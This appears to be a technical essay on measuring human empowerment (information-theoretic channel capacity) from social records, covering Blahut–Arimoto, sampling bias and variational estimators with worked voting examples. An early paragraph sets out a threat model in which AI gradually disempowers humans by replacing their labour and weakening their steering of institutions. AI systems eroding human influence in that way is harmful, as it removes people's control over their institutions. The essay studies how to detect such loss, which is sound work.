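# Estimating human empowerment from observational social data without a known dynamics model

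## What empowerment measures and what the measurement requires

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can change what happens next. It is a quantity from information theory, measured in bits. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a single measure that would cover a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank, each of which has more options than others of its kind without these advantages. Much of the later work has applied it to robots and to simulated creatures in small artificial worlds.

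Applied to people, empowerment would measure how far a population's votes, purchases or opinions can still determine what its institutions do. A researcher who writes a simulated world knows how it responds to every action and can make the agent try any of them. Researchers studying a society have neither that knowledge nor that control, only records of what people chose and what followed.

One reason to measure empowerment comes from an argument about artificial intelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hold that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and buying, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. AI that replaces the labour and thought would weaken both supports even without a takeover, and losses in one system would lead to losses in the others. *Why do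 we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this argument, but part of the dispute is empirical, and Kulveit and colleagues write that one must be able to "detect and quantify" the loss. They also concede that many of the systems in question have no external reference point. Their candidate indicators include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these track participation rather than influence, and even a large electorate can have no effect on policy. Only one of their indicators, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes, comes close to measuring influence. They give no formula for it, but empowerment could serve as one.

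### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Suppose a town holds a nonbinding yes-or-no vote on a proposal. The council adopts the proposal with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no. How much influence does the vote have?

An answer in bits starts from entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For a variable $X$ whose values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$, the entropy is

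$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for $n$ possible outcomes it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when all are equally likely. Shannon proved that entropy is the only formula, up to the choice of unit, that meets three modest requirements: small changes in the probabilities make small changes in the result, more equally likely outcomes mean more uncertainty, and breaking one choice into successive stages leaves the total uncertainty the same.

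Once the town has voted yes, the remaining uncertainty about the council's decision is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} + 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 \text{ bits}.$$

After a no vote, the remaining uncertainty about the decision is the same as after a yes, because the two terms in the sum only swap places. The average of these uncertainties, weighted by how often each vote occurs, is the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, where $X$ is the vote and $Y$ is the decision. Since both uncertainties are 0.722 bits, $H(Y|X)$ is also 0.722 bits, however often the town votes yes.

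Mutual information is the uncertainty that goes away when one learns the vote:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another. It is symmetric, so a vote carries as much information about the decision as the decision does about the vote. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) uses diagrams to explain mutual information, starting from basic probability.

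A channel is a rule giving the probability of each outcome for each possible input. For the town, the channel is the pair of adoption probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, and nothing else. How often people vote yes is no part of it. The mutual information does depend on that frequency, so one channel has many possible values of mutual information, and the largest of them, over all ways of distributing the inputs, is the channel capacity:

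$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

For the town, the conditional entropy stays at 0.722 bits, so maximizing $I(X;Y)$ means maximizing $H(Y)$. $H(Y)$ reaches its maximum of one bit when half the votes are yes, which makes adoption and rejection equally likely. The capacity is therefore $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$ bits.

Now suppose the town is cautious and votes yes only 5% of the time. The council then adopts with an overall probability of $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.23$. The entropy of a 23-to-77 split is $0.488 + 0.290 = 0.778$ bits. Although the council responds to each vote as before, the mutual information is now $0.778 - 0.722 = 0.056$ bits, a fifth of the capacity.

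| Share of yes votes | Overall probability of adoption | Entropy of the decision (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.778 | 0.056 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.904 | 0.182 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.278 |

### Empowerment as a capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagined an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of $n$ actions, and defined its empowerment as the capacity of the channel from that sequence to what the agent's sensor registers at the end:

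$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}).$$

$A_t^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions that starts at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the state of the sensor $n$ steps later. In the town example, the action is one vote and the sensor state is the council's decision, so empowerment is the 0.278 bits already computed.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that if every action has exactly one outcome, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. A town that could reliably pick any of four plans would therefore have two bits of empowerment. Noise reduces empowerment quickly. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) calculates the capacity of a yes/no channel like the town's that garbles its input a quarter of the time instead of a fifth, and the result is only about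 0.19 bits. Empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same result, or when the result is random and independent of the action.

Empowerment can be zero even when several outcomes remain possible, if a person's actions have no effect on which one occurs. This case matters for societies. Suppose a mayor takes over from the council and decides each proposal by coin toss. Some proposals are still adopted and others rejected, so a count of the town's possible outcomes would not fall, even though the vote no longer has any effect. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) favors empowerment over measures of reachability for this reason, because a state can remain reachable entirely through other people's actions.

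The definition leaves much open about what counts as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues measured results at the agent's own sensor and deliberately avoided a "god's eye view", but they allowed any variable downstream of the actions to be used instead. When studying a society, the researcher has to choose the outcome variable, and the empowerment value depends on that choice. Suppose the outcome is whether the road that the town voted on gets built. Builders finish an adopted road with probability 0.8, and a rejected road gets built some other way with probability 0.2. A yes vote then leads to a road with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and a no vote with probability 0.32. A further noisy step between action and outcome can never raise the capacity, and here it lowers it from 0.278 to 0.096 bits.

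The measurement also requires a choice about timing. The 2005 formula covers action sequences that the agent fixes in advance, but voters see what the last vote did before they cast the next. To cover agents that react in this way, Capdepuy replaced mutual information with directed information, which respects the order of events and so accounts for feedback. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats that version as the proper starting point. The two versions give the same value for a single vote and a single decision.

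Empowerment ignores how much the outcomes matter. A vote that reliably settles the colour of the park benches carries a full bit, so it ranks above a vote on the hospital that carries 0.278 bits. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several measures of power and considers this partly a merit, since empowerment requires no assumption about what people want and does not mistake luck for control. Someone who gets good outcomes whatever she does has no empowerment. The paper nevertheless keeps empowerment only as a sanity check, because a figure in bits does not measure what people can still attain by their own standards. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead bases its metric of human power on the capability to attain a wide variety of goals.

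Empowerment, measured in bits, is only partly linked to success at goals. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that, in a world with finitely many states, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for average success at randomly drawn goals, as long as the draw favours no state over another. But an agent with more empowerment can still do worse on average than one with less. In one of their examples, the agent with more bits can reliably reach either of two end states, while the agent that does better at random goals can aim at any of three but often lands in the wrong one. If people care mostly about things they cannot influence, a large number of bits may be of almost no use to them. A measured fall in empowerment would therefore show a loss of influence over the chosen outcome, but whether anyone should mind that loss is a separate question.

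### Potential and effective empowerment

A capacity is a maximum that the agent may never reach. Capdepuy therefore distinguished empowerment, which does not depend on how the agent behaves, from the "actual information flow", the amount of information the agent sends given how it really behaves. Ji and colleagues call these potential and effective empowerment, and note that people sometimes conflate them. In their example, a hiker on a summit with trails leading down on every side has potential empowerment, and gains effective empowerment by taking different trails to different places.

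In symbols, with $s$ for the present situation, $A$ for the action and $S'$ for the later state,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'|s), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s) = I(A;S'|s) \text{ under the choices that actually occur}.$$

Usage of the term varies. The formal definition in *The Geometry of Empowerment* takes a "skill", meaning a whole way of behaving, as its input and draws skills with equal probability. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which is about machines that help people, applies the term to a human's own actions at the frequencies with which that human takes them. The 2024 usage fits social records because no population spreads its choices evenly. In the town, potential empowerment is 0.278 bits, and effective empowerment is 0.056 bits when 5% of votes are yes.

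*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also gives a practical reason for preferring the effective quantity, which is that the only available samples come from current behaviour. This limitation is more severe for records of a society. Anything computed directly from them is a mutual information at the observed choice distribution, meaning the rates at which people made each choice. If the recorded association between choices and outcomes is causal, this figure is a lower bound on potential empowerment, which is the maximum over all choice distributions, but it may be far below that maximum.

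Effective empowerment can also mislead about change. Suppose a second town splits its votes evenly, and its council adopts with probability 0.64 after a yes and 0.36 after a no. Its effective empowerment is 0.057 bits, almost the same as the cautious town's 0.056. Yet the cautious town could send five times as much information through its council if it wished, while the second town is already at its limit. If effective empowerment fell from 0.278 to 0.056 bits over a decade, the council might have stopped listening, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or the town might have grown content and stopped asking for things. The full records could in principle distinguish these causes, which the single figure cannot, because they contain the adoption rate after each kind of vote as well as the frequency of the votes. One can compute a capacity from the adoption rates, but the difficulty is knowing whether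 those rates are the right ones.

### What a society does not supply

In Klyubin and colleagues' example maze, an agent can step in four directions or stay put. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences of five moves, and the agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares where those sequences can end. Anyone can compute this exactly because the program that runs the maze is also its transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. (When outcomes are noisy, a standard algorithm finds the maximum.) Capdepuy points out that empowerment is an exact quantity only for an outside observer who knows the true distributions. An agent inside the system has to estimate it from its own experience, and a social scientist studying the council is in much the same position because they have only its past decisions to work from.

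Past decisions would be enough if the votes had been free in the sense the definition requires. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain that whoever chooses the action is free to act and is not tied to any particular strategy. Capacity therefore assumes control over the input, and the channel in the formula describes what would happen under intervention, when a choice is set from outside and its usual causes no longer determine it. Setting a choice to $a$ is written $do(a)$, and $p(s'|do(a))$ can differ from $p(s'|a)$, the frequency of the outcome among cases where people happened to choose $a$.

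A choice and an outcome can be correlated without one influencing the other, usually because of a confounder, a common cause of both. A recession, for instance, may turn voters against a new library and also empty the budget that would have paid for it. Influence can also run backwards, as when the council makes its intentions known and the town votes accordingly. Salge and colleagues write in their 2013 introduction that observed frequencies are enough to compute empowerment if one can rule out any common cause and any reverse influence. This is easy when a designer picks a robot's motions at random, but it is most of the work of estimating empowerment for voters.

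Even without a confounder, the effect of a choice cannot be estimated from the data if people never make that choice. Estimation therefore requires overlap, which means that every choice of interest occurs with positive probability in every situation studied. If the town has always voted no, the records can be used to estimate the adoption rate after a no, which is 0.2, but not the rate after a yes. The capacity is zero if a yes makes no difference and 0.618 bits if it guarantees adoption, and the data are consistent with both values and everything in between. Effective empowerment in this town is correctly measured as exactly zero, but that value cannot be used to infer what a yes would do.

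Rarely chosen actions are nearly as hard to evaluate as actions never chosen, and social records tend to be short. If a town has records of 200 votes and 5% of them are yes, the adoption rate after a no rests on 190 cases and has a standard error of about 0.03, while the rate after a yes rests on ten cases and has a standard error of about 0.13. Two hundred comparable votes is a lot for one town, and pooling votes that aren't comparable can hide the town's influence. Suppose half the ballots asked whether to build a road and half whether to cancel one, but the records show only the yes or no and whether the road went ahead. On a ballot to build, the road goes ahead with probability 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no, and on a ballot to cancel, these probabilities are reversed. In the pooled records, roads go ahead half the time after either vote, so the pooled capacity is zero even though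 the town had 0.278 bits of influence on each ballot.

Empowerment computed without regard to the situation is at most the average of the values for each recognisable situation, which is at most the average of the values for the true states of the world. Salge and colleagues credit this general rule to Capdepuy. Sorting the data into finer bins brings the figure closer to the true value for each occasion, but it leaves fewer cases in each bin and more bins in which some choice never occurs. I see no way to avoid this trade-off without more data or stronger assumptions about which situations are alike.

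There is no way round this trade except more data or stronger assumptions about which situations are alike.

Finally, it is unclear whose empowerment the 0.278 bits measure. The formula has one agent with one input, but a vote combines the choices of many people. Suppose the town has 1,001 voters, and each treats the other thousand votes as fair coin tosses. A voter decides the result only if the others tie exactly, which has a probability of about 2.5%. Voting yes instead of no therefore raises the probability of adoption from roughly 0.492 to 0.508, which gives that voter a capacity of about 0.00017 bits. Multiplied by 1,001, this comes to 0.165 bits, well short of 0.278, so the town's empowerment is not the sum of its citizens'. Capdepuy treats several agents acting on one environment as users of a shared channel, and shows that coordination raises their empowerment for some such channels.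 The town is a simple example, because its people have the full 0.278 bits only if they can act as a bloc, which a researcher assumes by using "the public's choice" as the input.

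## Computing capacity when the response to each choice is known or fitted

The town's capacity of 0.278 bits was easy to find because its council garbled yes and no votes equally, so an even split of votes was best. Most institutions respond less evenly. Suppose a second council never adopts a proposal that the voters rejected, and adopts only half of those they approved. An even split of votes now gives 0.311 bits, but fewer yes votes would do slightly better, because a no has a certain result while a yes has an even chance of either result. The standard way to find the best split is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972.

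### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm starts from a table with one row per action, listing the probability of each outcome after that action. For the second council, the row for a yes is (0.5, 0.5) and the row for a no is (0, 1), where the first number in each row is the probability of adoption.

1. Choose any starting distribution $p(a)$ that gives every action some probability. Equal shares are the usual choice.
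2. Compute the overall outcome distribution, $q(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s'|a)$.
3. For each action, compute the divergence of its row from that overall distribution, $D_a = \sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\log_2 \frac{p(s'|a)}{q(s')}$. It is zero if the action leads to the same mix of outcomes as everything else, and large if its outcomes stand out.
4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{D_a}$, rescale so that the shares sum to one, and go back to step 2.

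With half the votes yes, the second council adopts a quarter of all proposals. The divergences are

$$D_{\text{yes}} = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.75} = 0.208, \qquad D_{\text{no}} = \log_2\frac{1}{0.75} = 0.415.$$

Step 4 turns the equal shares into $0.5 \times 2^{0.208} = 0.577$ for yes and $0.5 \times 2^{0.415} = 0.667$ for no. After rescaling, the share of yes votes is 0.464. The table shows the next passes and the limit.

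| Share of yes votes | Probability of adoption | $D_{\text{yes}}$ | $D_{\text{no}}$ | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 0.464 | 0.232 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 0.441 | 0.220 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| 0.426 | 0.213 | 0.289 | 0.345 | 0.321 |
| 0.400 (limit) | 0.200 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The mutual information in the last column is the average of the two divergences, weighted by the shares of the votes. It rises with every pass and never exceeds the capacity, so it is a lower bound. The larger of the two divergences is an upper bound. To see why, take any outcome distribution $q$, even a guess, and any way $p$ of distributing the actions. The average divergence of the rows from $q$ equals the mutual information under $p$ plus the divergence from $q$ of the outcomes that $p$ really produces. The second term cannot be negative,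 so the mutual information is at most the average divergence, which is at most the largest one. Since this is true for every $p$, it is true for the best one:

$$C \le \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\log_2\frac{p(s'|a)}{q(s')}.$$

*A near-optimal direct-sum theorem for communication complexity* (2020) includes a proof that the lowest bound obtainable this way is the capacity. At that point, every action in use has a divergence equal to the capacity, and no unused action has a larger one (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024, *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*). This is why both divergences in the last row of the table are 0.322.

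With the two bounds, the calculation can stop once the largest divergence exceeds the average by less than a chosen tolerance. Yu (2009), in *Squeezing the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm for faster convergence*, describes this as the usual stopping rule. In the example, the gap starts at 0.104 bits and falls below 0.001 after about ten reweightings. Some programs instead stop when the estimate hardly changes between passes, which is riskier because the estimate also changes little when convergence is slow. Yu proves that convergence is slow when the rows overlap heavily, as they do when influence is weak. For the single voter among 1,001, whose yes or no moved the probability of adoption between 0.492 and 0.508, the error would eventually shrink by at most 1.6% per pass. The capacity there is so small that the remaining error hardly matters in bits, but in a larger table a few weak actions can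 delay the answer for the rest.

The stopping rule guarantees the accuracy of the computed capacity, in bits, but not how close the shares are to the best ones. According to *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022), no general stopping rule for the shares can exist. A researcher can therefore be more confident in reporting how much a population could influence an outcome than in reporting which mix of choices would achieve that influence.

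### Long sequences and continuous outcomes

The algorithm needs finite lists of actions and outcomes, and a complete row for every action. Each sequence of actions needs its own row, so the number of rows grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. This growth has limited research on the deletion channel, which drops some of the bits sent through it without marking the gaps. Researchers had run the algorithm on strings of 17 bits by 2010 and 28 bits by 2023. In *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, Pinto and Ribeiro (2026) reached 31 bits with graphics processors and a program written for this one channel, but only for some of the possible output lengths. A town that holds one yes-or-no vote a year has about 2.1 billion possible voting histories after 31 years, the same as the number of 31-bit strings.

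Bounds can cover cases that the algorithm can't. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses the freedom to choose $q$ to derive upper bounds that hold for inputs of any length, and combines them with lower bounds from particular input patterns. The midpoint between the bounds is within 0.0095 bits of the capacity per transmitted bit. But the proof uses the exact rule by which the channel drops bits, and no one knows the equivalent rule for a legislature.

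Trying only some of the sequences also reduces the work. Salge and colleagues did this in a simulated block world where each sequence has only one possible result, so they only had to count reachable states. The estimate approaches the true value from below as more sequences are tried, because a sample can miss some reachable states but every state it finds is reachable. Suppose there are ten reachable states, and random sequences end in one of them 91% of the time and in each of the others 1% of the time. By their approximation, 100 sampled sequences find 6.7 states on average, which gives about 2.7 bits instead of the true 3.3.

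Skipping the maximization and giving every sequence equal probability can greatly underestimate capacity. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can reliably choose between two states, so its capacity is one bit, but equal probabilities give only about 0.08 bits.

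They were mainly concerned with systems with continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, where step 3 of the algorithm contains an integral instead of a sum. They estimated the integral by Monte Carlo, drawing random outcomes from each action's distribution and averaging the logarithm over the draws. The work per pass grows with the number of draws times the square of the number of sequences. The maze in the first section has 3,125 five-step sequences, so each pass would take nearly ten million evaluations per draw. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) replaced the sampling with formulas for normal distributions and tested the method on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics.

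Jung and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the agent knows how its world responds. Their agent recorded triplets of state, action and next state, and fitted Gaussian processes to them. A Gaussian process is a regression method that predicts a normal distribution, so it provides both the expected result and the noise used in the capacity formula. They fitted each action separately, using only the records in which the agent had taken it, so an action missing from the records would have had no fitted model. To predict several steps ahead, they used the average prediction for each step as the input to the next and ignored its uncertainty. They acknowledge that this tends to understate the variance, but consider the error negligible over three to five steps. Understating the noise makes outcomes look easier to tell apart, which tends to raise the computed capacity. A twenty-year policy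 forecast built the same way could overstate influence considerably.

If the response is close to linear, there is a much cheaper method. A linear-Gaussian channel has the form

$$s' = G a + \text{noise},$$

where $a$ is a list of numerical actions, $G$ is a matrix and the noise is normal. A singular value decomposition splits $G$ into independent directions, each of which multiplies the action by some factor $\sigma_i$. With noise of variance one in every direction and a limit $P$ on the total variance of the actions, the capacity is

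$$C = \max_{P_1 + P_2 + \cdots \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i), \qquad P_i = \max\left(0,\; \nu - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

The second formula gives the best allocation, called water-filling because it resembles pouring water over an uneven floor. The floor in direction $i$ has height $1/\sigma_i^2$, and $\nu$ is the water level at which the total allocation equals $P$. Suppose a group can move policy in two directions, with $\sigma^2$ equal to 4 and 1. If $P = 0.5$, the whole budget goes to the more responsive direction and the capacity is 0.79 bits. If $P = 1$, the level rises to 1.125, the second direction receives 0.125, and the capacity is 1.17 bits.

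The budget $P$ is a weak point in applying this method to people. A motor has a maximum power, but no one knows the natural limit on how widely an electorate's demands could vary. The capacity grows without bound as $P$ does, so comparing two periods would make sense only with the same budget in both, and the researcher would have to defend the choice of budget.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, learn $G$ from recorded trajectories. Neural networks first map the images or states, and the action sequences, to a representation where the response is approximately linear, and water-filling then gives the capacity. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the linear method to many agents. They approximate the joint dynamics by their linear response to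 small actions and give each agent a channel from its actions to its own future state, with other agents' actions treated as extra noise. The agents take turns solving their own water-filling problems, with the others held fixed, until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing alone. Under certain conditions, the procedure reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

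Shah and colleagues ran this method on a simulated flock of 125 agents. The computation per round grows with the square of the number of agents. When every agent moved to raise its own empowerment, the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. The method suits questions about individuals competing for space. It would understate what voters can do as a bloc, because it treats allies' votes as noise.

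### Sampling noise and false influence

Most of these calculations treat the probabilities $p(s'|a)$ as exact. The simplest approach with recorded data is to count how often each outcome followed each choice, use the fractions as the rows of $p(s'|a)$, and run the algorithm on them. Cell biologists use a similar two-step method. *Exploring the information transmission properties of noise-induced dynamics*, a study of brain tumour cells, estimates the distribution of responses to each signal and then maximizes mutual information over the signals.

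Even if every recorded response were causal, this procedure would find too much influence on average. A choice that appears 50 times will, by luck, have a somewhat different mix of outcomes from the next choice, and the formula counts the difference as control. One can work out the size of the error from a known error in entropy. *PAC Learnability for Reliable Communication over Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2024) uses the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(l-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ bits to an entropy computed from $N$ records of a variable with $l$ possible values, because small samples look less varied than their source. Mutual information is the entropy of the choices plus the entropy of the outcomes minus the entropy of the pairs. With $|A|$ choices and $|Y|$ outcomes there are $|A||Y|$ possible pairs, so the pairs have the largest error, and subtracting their entropy turns it into an overestimate:

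$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(|A||Y|-1) - (|A|-1) - (|Y|-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(|A|-1)(|Y|-1)}{2N\ln 2}.$$

With 1,000 records of 20 choices and 20 outcomes that have no connection between them, the formula gives $361/1{,}386 = 0.26$ bits, nearly as much as the first town's real influence over its council. This approximation is a little low because the average choice-outcome pair has only 2.5 records. If all choices and outcomes are equally common, the expected figure is about 0.29 bits.

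The bias depends on the number of records, so a change in record-keeping can look like a change in influence. Suppose the government keeps better records in the next decade and the researcher has 4,000 cases instead of 1,000. The first-order bias falls from 0.26 to 0.07 bits, so a population that had no influence in either decade would appear to have lost most of its influence. Comparing samples of equal size avoids most of this error.

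Detailed outcomes make the problem much worse. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, a paper on brain recordings, points out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with the number of quantities recorded together. Describing policy by ten yes-or-no features gives 1,024 possible outcomes. Suppose these are equally likely and an evenly split yes-or-no choice has no effect on them. With 1,000 records, the fitted mutual information would still average about 0.63 bits out of a possible one. This happens because many outcomes occur only once, and each of those seems to occur only after the choice that preceded it.

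Sorting the records by situation has a similar effect, because each situation needs its own table. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) estimates mutual information within groups directly from counts to measure unfairness in predictions. In this kind of estimate, the errors of the separate tables add up, so sorting the same records into five situations multiplies the first-order bias by five. As noted in the first section, finer sorting brings the true quantity closer to a population's influence on each occasion. But the estimate would also rise if the extra categories were meaningless, so a rise after sorting is weak evidence of hidden influence.

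Maximizing over the choices can add to the error. In the earlier example of the cautious town, with 200 recorded votes of which ten were yes, suppose that the council ignores the votes and adopts half of all proposals. By chance, it adopted seven of the ten approved proposals and 95 of the 190 rejected ones. A split at least as uneven as seven to three would happen about a third of the time. At the observed frequencies, the fitted mutual information is only 0.006 bits, since yes votes are rare. The capacity calculation weights yes and no nearly equally, so the row estimated from ten votes counts about as much as the row estimated from 190, and the result is 0.030 bits. Averaged over all chance outcomes, the estimated influence, which should be zero, is about 0.004 bits for the mutual information and 0.021 bits for the capacity. *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification*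 (2024) bounds the error of a slightly modified capacity by the error in the worst-estimated row, so more records of the common choices do little to tighten the bound.

Zhao and colleagues describe their linear estimator as unbiased, but it will also almost always overestimate capacity when the true $G$ is zero. A matrix fitted to noisy data will almost never be exactly zero, and any nonzero matrix gives a positive capacity.

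Measurement errors usually have the opposite effect. *Single-cell measurement quality in bits* treats measurement as a further noisy step after the cell's own response, which lowers the measured capacity, as the builders did in the road example. If clerks miscode policies at random, they lower a society's apparent influence in the same way. A fitted capacity is therefore neither a safe upper bound nor a safe lower bound.

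### Corrections and permutation tests

The most direct correction subtracts the first-order bias. It works well when every cell of the table has many records. In the example with 20 choices and 20 outcomes, it leaves about 0.03 bits of false influence. It requires knowing how many outcomes are possible, which is often a guess for policies.

Researchers can avoid the formula by shuffling, which means randomly reassigning the outcomes among the choices and recomputing the result. This destroys any connection between choices and outcomes but keeps the frequency of each. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* reports that shuffled recordings of neurons still give a positive information estimate, which is larger when there are fewer samples. One method it describes subtracts the average result of 500 shuffles from the original estimate.

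Subtracting the shuffled average can also remove real influence. Suppose each of the 20 choices always leads to its own outcome. The rows are then exactly right after a single record of each choice, and the fitted mutual information is very close to the true 4.3 bits. Shuffling would still produce about 0.29 bits, and subtracting that would leave only about 4.0. The shuffled average is the right correction when there is no influence, but it becomes less accurate as influence grows.

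For this reason shuffling is more reliable as a test of whether there is any connection. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* counted a neuron as informative only if its figure was higher than the maximum from 100 shuffles. Without any real connection, a single comparison would meet that standard about once in 101 tries. Testing a capacity requires repeating the whole maximization on each shuffled set, because otherwise the comparison leaves out the error that the maximization adds. In the town whose council ignored the votes, adopting seven of the ten approved proposals would fail such a test. If the council had instead adopted eight of the ten approved proposals and 38 of the 190 rejected ones, as the first town's council would on average, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would give as large a result.

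A random shuffle also assumes that the records are interchangeable. Public opinion and policy both drift over the years, and two unrelated drifting series will often seem connected, while their shuffled versions will not. The study of sparse neuronal activity used a cyclic shuffle for its significance test. This shuffle slides one series along the other and joins the ends, which preserves the ups and downs within each. It suits social records better, although a series of 40 yearly observations allows only 39 shifts.

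Fitting a simpler model reduces the bias. To first order, the false influence is $k/(2N\ln 2)$ bits, where $k$ is the number of parameters that describe how outcomes depend on choices and $N$ is the number of records. The full table with 20 choices and 20 outcomes has 361 such parameters. If choices and outcomes both lie on a scale, such as spending demanded and spending delivered, a model with a single slope has one, and the bias with 1,000 records falls from 0.26 to 0.0007 bits. However, the simpler model can miss influence that a single slope can't describe. If a government raises spending whenever demand is unusually high or unusually low, the best slope may be zero, and the estimated influence would then be zero too. Other estimators avoid modelling the response but have their own errors.

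## Variational and contrastive estimators and their statistical limits

A researcher can measure how well a council's decisions reveal the votes that came before them, instead of modelling how the council responds to votes. Mutual information is symmetric, so both directions give the same value. Estimators built on this idea train a classifier, usually a neural network, on pairs of choices and outcomes, and need no transition model. Many estimate a lower bound on the mutual information instead of its exact value.

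### Recovering the choice from the outcome

With $A$ for the choice, $S'$ for the later state and $s$ for the situation,

$$I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) - H(A|S',s).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once one has seen the outcome. Computing it requires the true probabilities $p(a|s',s)$ of each choice given the outcome, which nobody has. David Barber and Felix Agakov replaced them with a decoder $q(a|s',s)$, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to the possible choices after seeing the outcome. A wrong decoder always makes the choice look more uncertain than it is, by the average divergence of $q$ from $p$:

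$$-\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a|s',s)] = H(A|S',s) + \mathbb{E}\left[D(p\,\|\,q)\right] \ge H(A|S',s).$$

Substituting this into the first formula gives the variational lower bound:

$$I(A;S'|s) \ge H(A|s) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a|s',s)].$$

Mutual information is therefore at least the entropy of the choices plus the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the choices people made. The two quantities are equal when the decoder is exact.

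The cautious town votes yes 5% of the time, so the entropy of its votes is 0.286 bits. The probability that the vote was a yes is 17% after an adoption and 1.3% after a rejection, and a decoder that uses these probabilities gives the correct 0.056 bits. A decoder that ignores the decision and always assigns a yes vote 5% probability gives zero. A decoder fitted to a town that splits its votes evenly would assign 80% after an adoption and 20% after a rejection, which gives −0.436 bits for the cautious town. This lower bound is valid but useless, because mutual information is never negative.

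A researcher who fitted the decoder to data from a decade of even votes and kept using it in a cautious decade would see the estimate fall sharply, although the council had not changed. Refitting the decoder for each period fixes this, but it does not help if policies become harder to decode, for example because laws get longer. The decoder then becomes less accurate, and the bound falls even if the public's influence stays the same.

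The decoder also needs testing on records held out from training. A flexible network can memorise which choice preceded each outcome in its training records, and the bound computed on those records would then approach the full entropy of the choices, even for a council that ignores every vote.

### Maximizing over the actions

The bound applies to one fixed way of distributing the actions. To estimate empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, also maximized it over the action distribution, which they call the source. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first trains the decoder on recent experience, and then gives more weight to the actions that the decoder can identify from their outcomes. Apart from a limit on entropy that they add for stability, the best new source is

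$$p(a|s) \propto 2^{\,\mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a|s',s)]},$$

where the expectation is over the outcomes of action $a$. With an exact decoder this is the reweighting step of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in another form.

Replacing the exact table with neural networks makes larger problems feasible. Mohamed and Rezende tested their method on small simulated rooms with at most 400 states, five actions and a horizon of five steps. The networks' only input was images of the rooms. In a two-room world, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact Blahut–Arimoto values and an $R^2$ of 0.90, which suggests that they ranked the locations correctly but had somewhat inaccurate levels. The ranking is enough for a robot to find the most empowered location, but comparing empowerment between two decades also requires accurate levels, or at least an error that stays constant.

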